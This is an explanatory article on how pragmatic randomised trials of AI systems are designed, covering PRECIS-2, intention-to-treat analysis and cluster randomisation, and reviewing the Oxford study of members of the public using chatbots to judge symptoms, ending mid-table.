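# Pragmatic field trials of AI systems: how they are designed and what they have found

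## What a pragmatic trial is and how it differs from a capability test

A pragmatic trial is a randomised trial that tests whether offering an intervention helps people under ordinary conditions of use. The method comes from medicine. Since the British Medical Research Council published its randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, doctors have complained that results from closely managed trials may not hold for their own patients. Pragmatic trials are a response to that complaint. The intervention can be a drug, an operation, a course for nurses or software. Researchers now run such trials on AI systems, including chatbots that advise patients, tools that read scans, coding assistants and tutors.

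Most figures about the abilities of AI systems come from capability tests, which measure what a system can do on set tasks, such as a benchmark of exam questions, with no ordinary user or workplace involved. These tests are cheap and quick, and a developer can repeat them on every new version. A controlled user study falls between a capability test and a pragmatic trial. It is an experiment in which recruited people use an AI system on tasks set by the researchers.

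### Three questions about one tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that suggests diagnoses to general practitioners (GPs) during a consultation. In a capability test, researchers might give the model 500 written cases with known diagnoses and count the correct answers, to learn whether it can do the task. In a controlled user study, they might set the same cases to 100 GPs and give half of the GPs the tool, to learn whether doctors can do the task with it. In a pragmatic trial, they would switch the tool on in some randomly chosen practices, leave the others as they were, and compare what happened to patients over the following months. Only the pragmatic trial would test whether offering the tool in ordinary conditions makes a difference to patients.

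A good result at one stage does not guarantee a good result at the next. People may describe a case badly to a capable model or disregard its answer. In an Oxford study of members of the public judging symptoms, chatbots did far better alone than people did with their help. A GP who used the tool well in a study may never open it when busy, or may open it mainly for cases that were already clear. A better diagnosis may also leave the patient no better off, because many complaints clear up whatever the doctor decides. But a model with middling exam scores might still do good if it reminds tired clinicians of a check they tend to skip, so a capability score does not set an upper limit on the benefit either.

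A disappointing result from a pragmatic trial is hard to interpret. If patients in the two groups of practices fare alike, the model may have been wrong, the GPs may have ignored it, or it may have improved decisions that did not affect patients' health. Researchers therefore measure uptake, which is either the share of people offered a system who use it or how often they use it when they could. They also distinguish process outcomes, which describe how the work was done (such as the quality of a diagnosis or a clinical note), from patient outcomes, which describe what happened to the patient (such as recovery, hospital admission or death).

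### What random assignment establishes

Suppose a health service lets each practice decide whether to switch on the diagnostic tool, and a year later the practices that did have sent fewer patients to hospital. The tool may have kept people out of hospital, or the practices that wanted it may have had more staff or younger patients. An analyst can adjust for staffing and age if someone recorded them, but not for unrecorded differences, such as how energetic the practice manager is.

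Random assignment deals with both kinds of difference. If a computer randomly chooses which practices get the tool, energetic managers will tend to be spread evenly across the two groups (the "arms" of the trial), as will every other characteristic, recorded or not. Chance will still leave some imbalance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce, and they report the effect with a corresponding margin of uncertainty.

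A pragmatic trial that assigns an AI tool at random can support a causal claim, although people often assume that evidence from the field shows only correlation. Random assignment makes this possible wherever the study takes place. The claim concerns the effect of offering the tool, for example that making it available to these practices lowered admissions by a certain amount. The trial does not explain why admissions fell. The model's advice may have caused the drop, but so may the training session that came with it, or the extra care doctors take when they know they are being observed. A manager deciding whether to buy the whole package can act on the result without that explanation, but an engineer trying to improve the model needs it.

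Randomisation secures internal validity, meaning that the comparison within the trial is free of bias. Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Making clinical trials more relevant*, point out that randomisation does nothing by itself to promote external validity, the extent to which the result holds for other people, places, times and versions of the system. They also planned research to test their hypotheses that pragmatic trials give up no internal validity in exchange for external validity, and that explanatory trials overstate effects.

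### The distinction of 1967

The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch named explanatory and pragmatic trials in a 1967 paper. Merrick Zwarenstein retraces their argument in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (2016). Schwartz and Lellouch argued that most trials of treatments were "inadequately formulated" from the start, because their designers had not decided whether to test a hypothesis about how a treatment acts (an explanatory trial) or to choose between treatments (a pragmatic trial).

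Their example was a cancer trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy preceded by thirty days of chemotherapy to sensitise the tumour. A researcher who wants to know whether sensitisation works should delay the comparison group's radiotherapy to day 31, so that the two groups differ only in the chemotherapy. A doctor who wants to know which treatment to give should start that group's radiotherapy at once, because in practice a doctor would never make a patient wait a month for no benefit. Both designs are randomised and sound, but they could give opposite answers, since a month's delay may do more harm than sensitisation does good.

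Researchers testing the GPs' diagnostic tool face the same choice. To isolate the value of the model's advice, they could give doctors in the control group an otherwise identical screen that prompts them to pause for the same length of time but offers no suggestions. To find out whether a practice should adopt the tool, they would let the control group work as usual and count the time the tool takes, and any benefit of the pause itself, as part of its effect.

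An explanatory trial of a drug usually gives the control group a placebo, so that patients' expectations cancel out. A pragmatic trial usually has no placebo, and any effect of those expectations counts as part of the treatment's effect. Zwarenstein traces the contrast to Paris in the 1780s, where Franz Mesmer proposed to compare patients he had treated by "animal magnetism" with patients of ordinary doctors. A Royal Commission wanted to know whether the magnetism existed, and ran a blinded test that found no sign of it. Mesmer's patients might well have felt better anyway, so his comparison could have favoured the treatment. This risk is greatest for outcomes that people report about themselves. A GP knows when an AI tool is on the screen, and may rate the consultation more highly because of it. Expectations are less likely to affect hospital admissions and deaths.

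Two trials published in 1986 show how much design choices can affect a trial. Both tested the same dose of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase after a heart attack. The more explanatory one, ISAM, ran only in specialist hospitals, used placebo infusions, excluded patients over 75 and took only those who arrived within six hours of their first symptoms. It enrolled about 1,700 people and found no statistically significant difference in deaths at 21 days. The more pragmatic one, GISSI, ran in 176 coronary care units, more than 90% of those in Italy, and compared streptokinase plus usual care with usual care alone. It excluded only patients who had a medical reason not to take the drug or who arrived after more than twelve hours. Among its 11,806 patients, 10.7% of those assigned streptokinase died within 21 days, compared with 13% of the others. GISSI's result was clearer in large part because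 the trial was bigger, so the comparison doesn't prove that realism produces clearer answers. But GISSI could be that big because its design gave hospitals so little extra work.

Trialists conventionally limit both the risk of declaring a difference where none exists and the risk of missing a real one. Schwartz and Lellouch also proposed that pragmatic trials control only the risk of recommending the worse treatment, because a doctor choosing between two equally good treatments loses nothing by picking either. This would cut the required number of patients by more than half, but almost nobody adopted it. The reasoning transfers poorly to AI because the alternative to an AI tool is usually to carry on without one. A false finding of benefit then does harm, since a tool that achieves nothing still costs money and takes up attention.

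### The nine domains of PRECIS-2

Later writers shifted the emphasis from mechanisms to conditions. In *The PRECIS-2 tool*, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) phrase the explanatory question as "Can this intervention work under ideal conditions?" and the pragmatic one as "Does this intervention work under usual conditions?" They developed PRECIS-2 with help from more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers. It divides a trial's design into nine domains. Trial planners score each domain from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), plot the scores on a nine-spoke wheel, and check whether the shape suits their intended purpose. The table applies the domains to the GPs' diagnostic tool.

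| Domain | Explanatory choice | Pragmatic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | GPs who pass a test of skill with the tool; patients with a single, well-documented complaint | All GPs and patients who would encounter the tool if the health service bought it |
| Recruitment | Advertisements and payments that attract enthusiasts | The usual channel by which practices hear of new software |
| Setting | One university practice with its own technical staff | Practices of varied size and location, like the likely buyers |
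| Organisation | Extra staff, longer appointments and a researcher on call | Existing staff, computers and appointment times |
| Flexibility of delivery | A script that fixes when to open the tool and what to type | GPs decide when and how to consult it |
| Flexibility of adherence | Researchers monitor use, chase GPs who stop and drop those who rarely use it | No encouragement beyond what a practice would normally give |
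| Follow-up | Additional visits and frequent questionnaires | Routine health records, with no extra contact |
| Primary outcome | An expert panel's rating of each diagnosis | Recovery, or admission to hospital |
| Primary analysis | Only consultations in which the GP used the tool | All patients, in the arm to which chance assigned their practice |

Every score depends on where people will apply the result. A trial confined to the most specialised intensive care units in a country is pragmatic if its results are meant for those units, but much less pragmatic if they are meant for all intensive care units. A narrow eligibility rule does not lower the score if ordinary practice follows the same rule. Loudon and colleagues give a 5 for eligibility to a trial in rural South Africa that accepted anyone aged 15 or over with suspected asthma on a crude clinical diagnosis, since the clinics had no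 standard breathing tests to confirm it. They suggest a 2 for a trial of treatments for Bell's palsy because a hospital specialist had to confirm each case of this facial paralysis, which GPs ordinarily diagnose themselves.

How a trial recruits can affect who takes part, even when the eligibility rules are broad. An asthma trial in 53 British practices first sought patients by postal questionnaire, but people who return questionnaires may be healthier and more conscientious than people who turn up at a clinic. When too few patients joined this way, the researchers also recruited at clinic visits, and the suggested score rose from 2 to 3. Relying on volunteers could cause the same problem in an AI trial, perhaps to a greater degree, because an interest in new software would also make a person use it well.

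Organisation is the domain where an AI trial can most easily overstate its tool's benefit. Extra training, support and other resources lower the score unless they are essential to the intervention and the protocol describes them as part of it. Half a day of training is part of the intervention if the company includes it with every sale. But if the researchers add it because GPs struggle without it, the trial measures the effect of a combination of tool and training that no practice will be able to buy.

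A trial is most pragmatic on adherence when it takes no special measures to make people use the intervention. This matters more for software than for surgery, where adherence is hardly an issue once the patient has consented. GPs don't have to open a diagnostic tool, and if trial staff phone those who neglect it, the trial will record a level of use that disappears when the calls stop.

It is also not entirely clear whose adherence and whose outcome should count, because the original tool was designed mostly for trials of treatments for patients, whereas many AI systems are used by professionals. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the nine domains for trials that try to change what healthcare workers do. In this version, the trial team scores the primary outcome by its importance to the professionals. A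 trial that measures whether an AI system for writing clinical notes reduces minutes spent on paperwork could then score 5 for its primary outcome, but the same outcome would score poorly on the patient-centred scale. The provider-focused version suits strategies for spreading a treatment that other research has already shown to be valuable. The patient-centred scale is more informative when nobody yet knows whether the AI helps patients.

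The choice of outcome deserves the same care in any trial. Loudon and colleagues argue that the pragmatic outcome for a programme to prevent falls among elderly people is the number of falls, and that bone density and muscle strength are too indirect. Diagnostic accuracy is a similarly indirect measure of whether patients recover.

### A matter of degree

Few trials are wholly pragmatic or wholly explanatory, and a high PRECIS-2 score doesn't show that a trial was done well. PRECIS-2 covers only applicability, so a trial could score 5 in all nine domains and still have randomised participants badly. Even so, "pragmatic" has become a term of praise. In *Real-world evidence*, Dal-Ré, Janiaud and Ioannidis (2018) found 615 randomised trials with "pragmatic" or "naturalistic" in their titles, more than half of them published since 2014. They examined the 89 that tested medicines and found that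 32 (36%) used a placebo, tested a drug before it was licensed, or ran in a single centre. They judged that none of these 32 deserved the label. For interventions other than medicines, they thought outsiders could seldom tell from the published report whether a trial deserved it.

Their remedy was for investigators to score their own trials and for journals to publish the scores. They also mentioned a possible threshold of at least 4 in four or five domains and 3 in the rest. Neta and Johnson (2018), in *Informing real-world practice with real-world evidence*, were sympathetic but doubtful. They had asked raters to score five pragmatic trials, and the raters disagreed widely despite shared training and detailed information, partly because they had different ideas of what "usual care" was. There was also no agreed threshold. Neta and Johnson defended some single-centre trials too, because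 one specialised clinic may be where the treatment normally happens. Self-scoring adds another difficulty. Loudon and colleagues had noted in 2013, from a study of the tool's first version, that people who worked on a trial rated it as more pragmatic than independent raters did, whether from bias or from better knowledge. A later paper, *The importance of decision intent*, rejects sorting trials by score alone and asks readers to consider what decision the trial was meant to inform. It therefore helps to examine an AI trial one domain at a time, since a trial that recruits every practice in a region may still use a panel's opinion as its outcome.

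### Whom to count in the analysis

Some people in the arm with the tool will not use it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the intervention. A per-protocol analysis compares only those who used or received it as planned. An "as treated" analysis groups people by what they received, regardless of assignment. Per-protocol analysis loses some of randomisation's protection against bias, although it sounds like the fairer test of the tool.

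In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients attend practices with the tool and 1,000 attend practices without it, and the tool has no effect. Half the patients in each arm see a keen, well-organised GP and recover 80% of the time; the other half see an overstretched GP and recover 60% of the time. Recovery is 70% in both arms, so the intention-to-treat analysis correctly shows no difference. But if only the keen GPs open the tool, the per-protocol analysis compares their 80% with the control arm's 70% and shows a gain of ten percentage points. This gain arises only because the analysis excludes the overstretched GPs' patients from the tool arm but not from the control arm, where no GP had the tool and its use therefore can't identify the keen ones.

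Schwartz and Lellouch may have been the first to describe the intention-to-treat idea. They reasoned that patients who abandon a treatment during a trial resemble those who will abandon it afterwards, and so belong in a pragmatic comparison. Regulators came to insist on intention-to-treat analysis after a trial of the drug anturane in heart-attack patients. According to the James Lind Library article, a reanalysis for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restored patients whom the original analysis had left out, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Intention-to-treat is now the norm in explanatory trials too, so its use is weak evidence that a trial is pragmatic.

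Intention-to-treat analysis dilutes a tool's measured effect when the tool isn't used for everyone assigned to it. If the tool raises recovery by ten percentage points among patients whose GP uses it, does nothing for the others, and GPs use it for one patient in five, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect it must detect, so this trial would need about 25 times as many patients as one in which GPs used the tool for everyone. The 2-point figure is still the right one for a health service deciding whether to buy the tool, provided that uptake after the purchase would be similar. Dilution is more likely to mislead in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new method is no worse than the old one, because people who ignore their assignment make the two arms look alike and so make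 a finding of non-inferiority more likely.

### Randomising groups, and what it costs

Researchers can randomise individual patients in a drug trial, but this works badly for the diagnostic tool because a GP who sees its suggestions for one patient may remember them when treating the next, or discuss them with colleagues. This exposure of the control arm to the intervention is called contamination, and it shrinks the measured difference between the arms. Researchers often avoid it by cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, such as a clinician's patients or a practice, to one arm or the other.

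Randomising whole practices instead of individual patients reduces a trial's statistical precision. Patients of the same practice resemble one another because they share a neighbourhood and a set of doctors, so the fiftieth patient from one practice adds less information than the first patient from a new one. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike members of a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different clusters and 1 if they are identical.

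The loss follows from a short calculation. Let each patient's outcome have variance σ², and let a cluster contain *m* patients. If the patients were independent, the variance of their total would be *m*σ². Correlation adds a term for every ordered pair of patients. There are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, each contributing ICC × σ², which gives

variance of the total = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Assuming clusters of equal size, a cluster-randomised trial needs a sample this many times as large to be as precise as a trial that randomises individuals.

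Even a weak resemblance between patients in the same practice greatly reduces the information a trial provides. With 20 practices of 50 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 290 independent ones. An analyst who overlooked the clustering would report a margin of error a little over half its true width. Doubling each practice to 100 patients raises the effective number only from 290 to about 336, while doubling the number of practices raises it to 580. With this ICC, a practice can never provide more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent patients, however many it recruits. An AI trial with records from tens of thousands of patients may therefore have a small effective sample size if they all come from a dozen clinics. Randomly assigning a dozen clinics is also much less likely to produce balanced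 groups than randomly assigning a thousand patients.

### How researchers have evaluated AI in medicine

Medicine has been running such trials the longest, but counts of its AI research show that little of it took place in real conditions. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) summarises a review of 519 health care evaluations of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The others used exam questions, invented cases and questions written by experts. About half tested medical knowledge, mainly through licensing exams; 19.5% dealt with diagnosis and 9.2% with treatment recommendations, while administrative work such as billing and note-writing received less attention. Even the 5% figure overstates how much testing was done in real conditions, because a model that answers questions about stored patient records is still taking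 a capability test.

Randomised trials did exist, mostly of older kinds of AI. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials, published between January 2018 and November 2023, in which the AI affected patients' care. Of these, 37 were in gastroenterology, largely tests of software that analyses live endoscopy video, and four research groups or companies had produced 24 of those. Only three of the 86 tested systems that worked on free text.

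Of the 86 trials, 70 (81%) reported a favourable result on their main outcome, and one found that the AI did significantly worse. Han and colleagues warn that publication bias is likely, since trials that fail are published less often. The designs also give reason for caution. Fifty-four trials (63%) ran in a single centre, which would disqualify them as pragmatic on Dal-Ré and colleagues' criterion, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. In 46 trials (54%) the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, for instance how many growths the doctor detected. Of the 52 trials that reported the effect on working time, 18 found a significant saving, 13 a significant increase and 21 no clear change. Of the 63 trials published from 2021 onwards, 12 cited the reporting guidelines for AI trials.

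Both counts are now out of date, and a newer one covers only ophthalmology. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a systematic review of October 2025, includes 187 evaluations. Of these, 45 (24.1%) tested models on real patient data, 94 used virtual patients or questions unconnected with any case, and 48 gave too little detail for the reviewers to identify the data source. The share using real patient data is much larger than 5%, though ophthalmology may always have differed from the average for health care as a whole.

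## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms: the Oxford study

In early 2026 ChatGPT was receiving more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers from large language models (LLMs) help people judge symptoms, with 1,298 adults in the UK. The Oxford-led experiment was a controlled user study with random assignment, not a pragmatic trial.

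### Ten scenarios and four arms

Three doctors directed the writing of ten short scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke with bleeding around the brain. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, with enough irrelevant detail that a reader had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

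The researchers recruited participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and paid them £2.25 each. They selected each arm to resemble the UK's adult population. In three arms, participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per scenario. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, and participants did not know which model they had. People in the control arm could use whatever they normally used at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) website.

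Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they based it on. The team collected 600 responses in each arm. They counted a course of action as right only if it matched the doctors' choice, but counted the named conditions as right if at least one was in the answer key.

### The models alone and the people who used them

The researchers also gave the models the scenarios and both questions directly, 60 times per scenario. On average, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did much worse at identifying a relevant condition and somewhat worse at choosing the right course of action.

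| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
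| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People in the control arm named a relevant condition significantly more often than chatbot users did, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News reports figures of more than 40% for people who used search tools and about 35% for chatbot users. The control arm was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags". No chatbot arm differed significantly from the control arm in choosing the right course of action. Across the whole study, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

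Chance is unlikely to explain the control arm's advantage in naming conditions. The researchers treated the 600 responses in each arm as independent, although many participants supplied two. But with two responses per person, the design effect is 1 + ICC, which cannot exceed 2, and even a design effect of 2 would leave the lower end of the interval at about 1.3. The result for the course of action is less certain. With 600 responses per arm, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 5.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

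Summaries of the study have both understated and overstated how badly chatbot users did. Its abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they were at naming conditions. In a summary for the project's website, Bean and colleagues wrote that "people are better off not using chatbots", which goes too far, since people chose where to seek care about as well with a chatbot as without one. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), quotes Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warning that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the advice in the transcripts was dangerous, but people who searched the web made the wrong choice about as often, and the study could not measure harm.

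Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably reflect how much they had been helped. In a survey afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control arm to recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing a course of action and had named fewer relevant conditions. If satisfaction had been the main outcome, the results would have favoured GPT-4o.

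### Where the information was lost

To find out where conversations went wrong, Bean and colleagues searched the transcripts for mentions of relevant conditions. The chatbots mentioned at least one in about 69% of conversations on average, down from 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. So about 26 percentage points of the loss occurred during the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

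Participants were little better than chance at picking relevant conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant.

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the same gap at 61 points. It attributes 12 points to the difference between doctors' and patients' descriptions, 19 to the move from a single question to a dialogue, and 30 to what people did with the answer. These shares may depend on the order in which an analyst removes each difference. In both calculations, though, about half the loss came after the chatbot had made a relevant suggestion, when better medical knowledge in the model would not obviously help.

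The Oxford team also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these conversations, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In the other nine, the description stayed incomplete. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. One participant held back a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

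The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a user in Britain part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some participants noticed such errors and redirected the conversation. These 30 conversations, out of 1,800, show some kinds of error that occurred but are too few to estimate how common each is.

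Two conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage have attracted the most attention. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was told that it was an emergency, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the signs that separate this kind of stroke from a migraine. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the answers reflected a real medical difference. GPT-4o should still have asked the second participant how the headache had begun, because a stiff neck was already a warning sign.

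A chatbot may be partly to blame when users leave out relevant facts, because it could have asked for them. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) argues that learning what to ask a layperson is an important part of a doctor's training, and sees no barrier in principle to a model learning to take an adequate medical history. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports qualitative evidence that laypeople value a chatbot that asks for context first, even when this delays the answer by several turns.

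An earlier German trial suggests that complete symptom descriptions would not be enough for chatbots to improve people's decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to judge how urgently a patient needed care, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and asked them to judge again. The researchers entered the cases themselves, so participants could not leave anything out. Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's left it practically unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. ChatGPT's advice may have been less accurate than Ada's. But the improvement with Ada shows that laypeople can use good advice, at least when they read it on a results screen.

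### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A cheaper test that could predict these failures would save developers a great deal of money. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the study's answer keys, then compared each model's score on the questions for a scenario with its users' results on that scenario. The models' exam scores were higher than the users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

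This lack of correlation may be partly noise. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a single answer could change the score for those scenarios by 10 to 17 points. But even a perfect exam score would not measure whether users remember to mention all their symptoms.

In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the human participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their answers also varied far less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

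A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it identified the scenarios in which people struggle. Bean and colleagues checked this by regressing the human scores on the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in simulated scores went with a ten-point rise in human scores. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models, and for naming conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, from 0.25 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship remains possible in places, but none of the margins extends to a slope of 1. The finding covers only one way of simulating patients, with one model and one set of instructions. A simulation built from records of how real people leave out information might do better.

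Raman and colleagues argue that realistic messages and dialogues can bring a benchmark closer to ordinary use, but that no collection of recorded conversations can establish whether a new user will follow the advice. They propose that designers publish the assumptions behind each benchmark, and that anyone planning to deploy a model test those assumptions in stages, ending with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

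### How close the study came to ordinary use

The study's most pragmatic feature was its control arm, whose participants searched the web or relied on common sense, as people would if they didn't ask a chatbot. This was a demanding comparator because the NHS website is free and written for patients. Contamination was limited, since control participants relied on language models much less than participants in the chatbot arms did, and search engines seldom showed AI summaries at the time. The study was also open to any English-speaking adult in the UK.

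The study's recruitment was much less pragmatic. People who sign up to complete online studies for money are used to following written instructions on a screen, whatever their age or sex. People who open a chatbot when they fall ill are a different group. The study would also score near the bottom of the PRECIS-2 scale for adherence, because participants in the chatbot arms had to use the chatbot. It therefore estimates the effect of telling people to use one. In ordinary life, people who find chatbots unhelpful can stop using them, and those who are good at asking questions may use them more.

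Acting out an illness differs from having one in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants had a written description that contained every important symptom, in words they could repeat, whereas a real patient may not have noticed that a headache began suddenly. But participants had only that description to consult if the chatbot asked an unexpected question, while a real patient can check where it hurts. Participants also had little reason to persist, because they were not in pain, their fee did not depend on their answers, and a wrong choice had no consequences. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed at this stage. Other trials have run such tests with real patients.

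These weaknesses affect the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between arms. A bored participant would do worse with either a chatbot or a search engine, and random assignment spreads such people across the arms. The model tested alone is not subject to boredom and is given the whole scenario. The artificial task may therefore account for some of the 61-point gap, but it is a less plausible explanation for the finding that chatbot users did no better than the control arm.

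The study also departed from ordinary use by replacing 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 arms whose chatbots failed to respond. This was sensible in a study of conversations, but a pragmatic trial would have kept those people in an intention-to-treat analysis, because chatbots also fail to respond when patients use them outside a study.

### Old models, scripted symptoms and the scoring of conditions

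All three models are now old, but Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that they were state of the art in late 2024 and already so accurate on the scenarios that more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. The paper more cautiously describes its results as a lower bound on performance. It predicts that newer models will do better on benchmarks but leaves open whether their users would benefit.

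Mahdi's reply is convincing about naming conditions, where the models alone were right 94.9% of the time, but less so about the course of action, where they were right only 56.3% of the time. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of earlier studies, found that language models alone judged the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Such scores depend on how many options a test offers, but they suggest that the Oxford models had room to improve. A newer model might also converse better, for instance by asking how a headache began, which would address the problem Mahdi describes.

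The researchers scripted symptoms of common conditions that they could describe without technical language, and these are the easiest conditions to look up. They accept that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms, where a web search may be less useful and a chatbot might help more.

The scoring of conditions can also be criticised. The researchers asked participants to explain their choice by naming every relevant condition, which is not quite the same as asking for a diagnosis. Someone could rightly go to hospital with a frightening headache without being able to name a cause. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the scoring favoured long lists, and participants gave short ones. A model that listed more conditions when answering alone would have had more chances to match the answer key, which could account for some of the gap. Spelling is unlikely to have mattered much,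 because the scoring software tolerated small differences and was about 96% accurate at recognising correct answers in a hand-checked sample of 200. The researchers scored every arm by the same rule, so it cannot easily explain the control arm's advantage.

### Attempts to repeat the study with newer models

The closest replication using 2025 models is a Chinese trial whose registry entry appears in Syfrah (2025). Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to enrol 6,360 people, assign them to either a DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine, and have each person judge one of 48 written cases before and after using the assigned tool. Data collection ended in July 2025, but the registry entry, last updated that November, contains no results. The researchers exclude anyone in the search arm who finishes in under three minutes and anyone in the chatbot arm who finishes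 in under six. Chatting may take longer than searching, but the stricter limit could remove more of the hasty participants from the chatbot arm and make the chatbot look better than it is.

Tests of 2026 models have mostly not involved human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases built from 30 scenarios. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much such a test reveals. It gave cases to five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first as exam-style prompts and then as messages like those a patient might write, with no fixed answer options. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompts and 70.1% with the patient-style messages. An exam format can therefore understate how well a model would advise a patient,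 though it can also overstate how much the patient would benefit. Both studies tested the capability of the models alone, without real people deciding what to mention, so they cannot show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed.

A trial in Lahore is testing a remedy that does not rely on a newer model. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it began in July 2026 and will compare two versions of GPT-4o among 220 people. One is the standard chatbot. The other must ask clarifying questions before it suggests anything, then set out the possible conditions, how likely each is, and where to seek care. These changes address both points at which information was lost in the Oxford conversations, but the trial tests them together and so cannot show which matters more. It also cannot show whether the modified version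 is better than a web search, because both groups have a chatbot. The researchers will switch off the AI summaries that search engines now display, which keeps the summaries from affecting the comparison but makes searches in the trial less like ordinary ones in 2026. They expect to finish in July 2027.

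## Chatbots used by real patients: measuring what people do

People in the Oxford study judged an imaginary patient's symptoms, so Bean and colleagues could measure only the choices people said they would make. A trial with real patients can measure four kinds of outcome, in order of time: what patients understand, what they say they will do, what they do, and what happens to their health.

When a chatbot advises a patient, success at one step is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Suppose it advises a man with a persistent cough to see his GP this week. He may understand that someone should examine him but decide to wait, because he fears the diagnosis or cannot take time off work. He may intend to book but find no free appointment. He may see the GP, get the right treatment and recover no sooner than he would have at home, since most coughs clear up by themselves.

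| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
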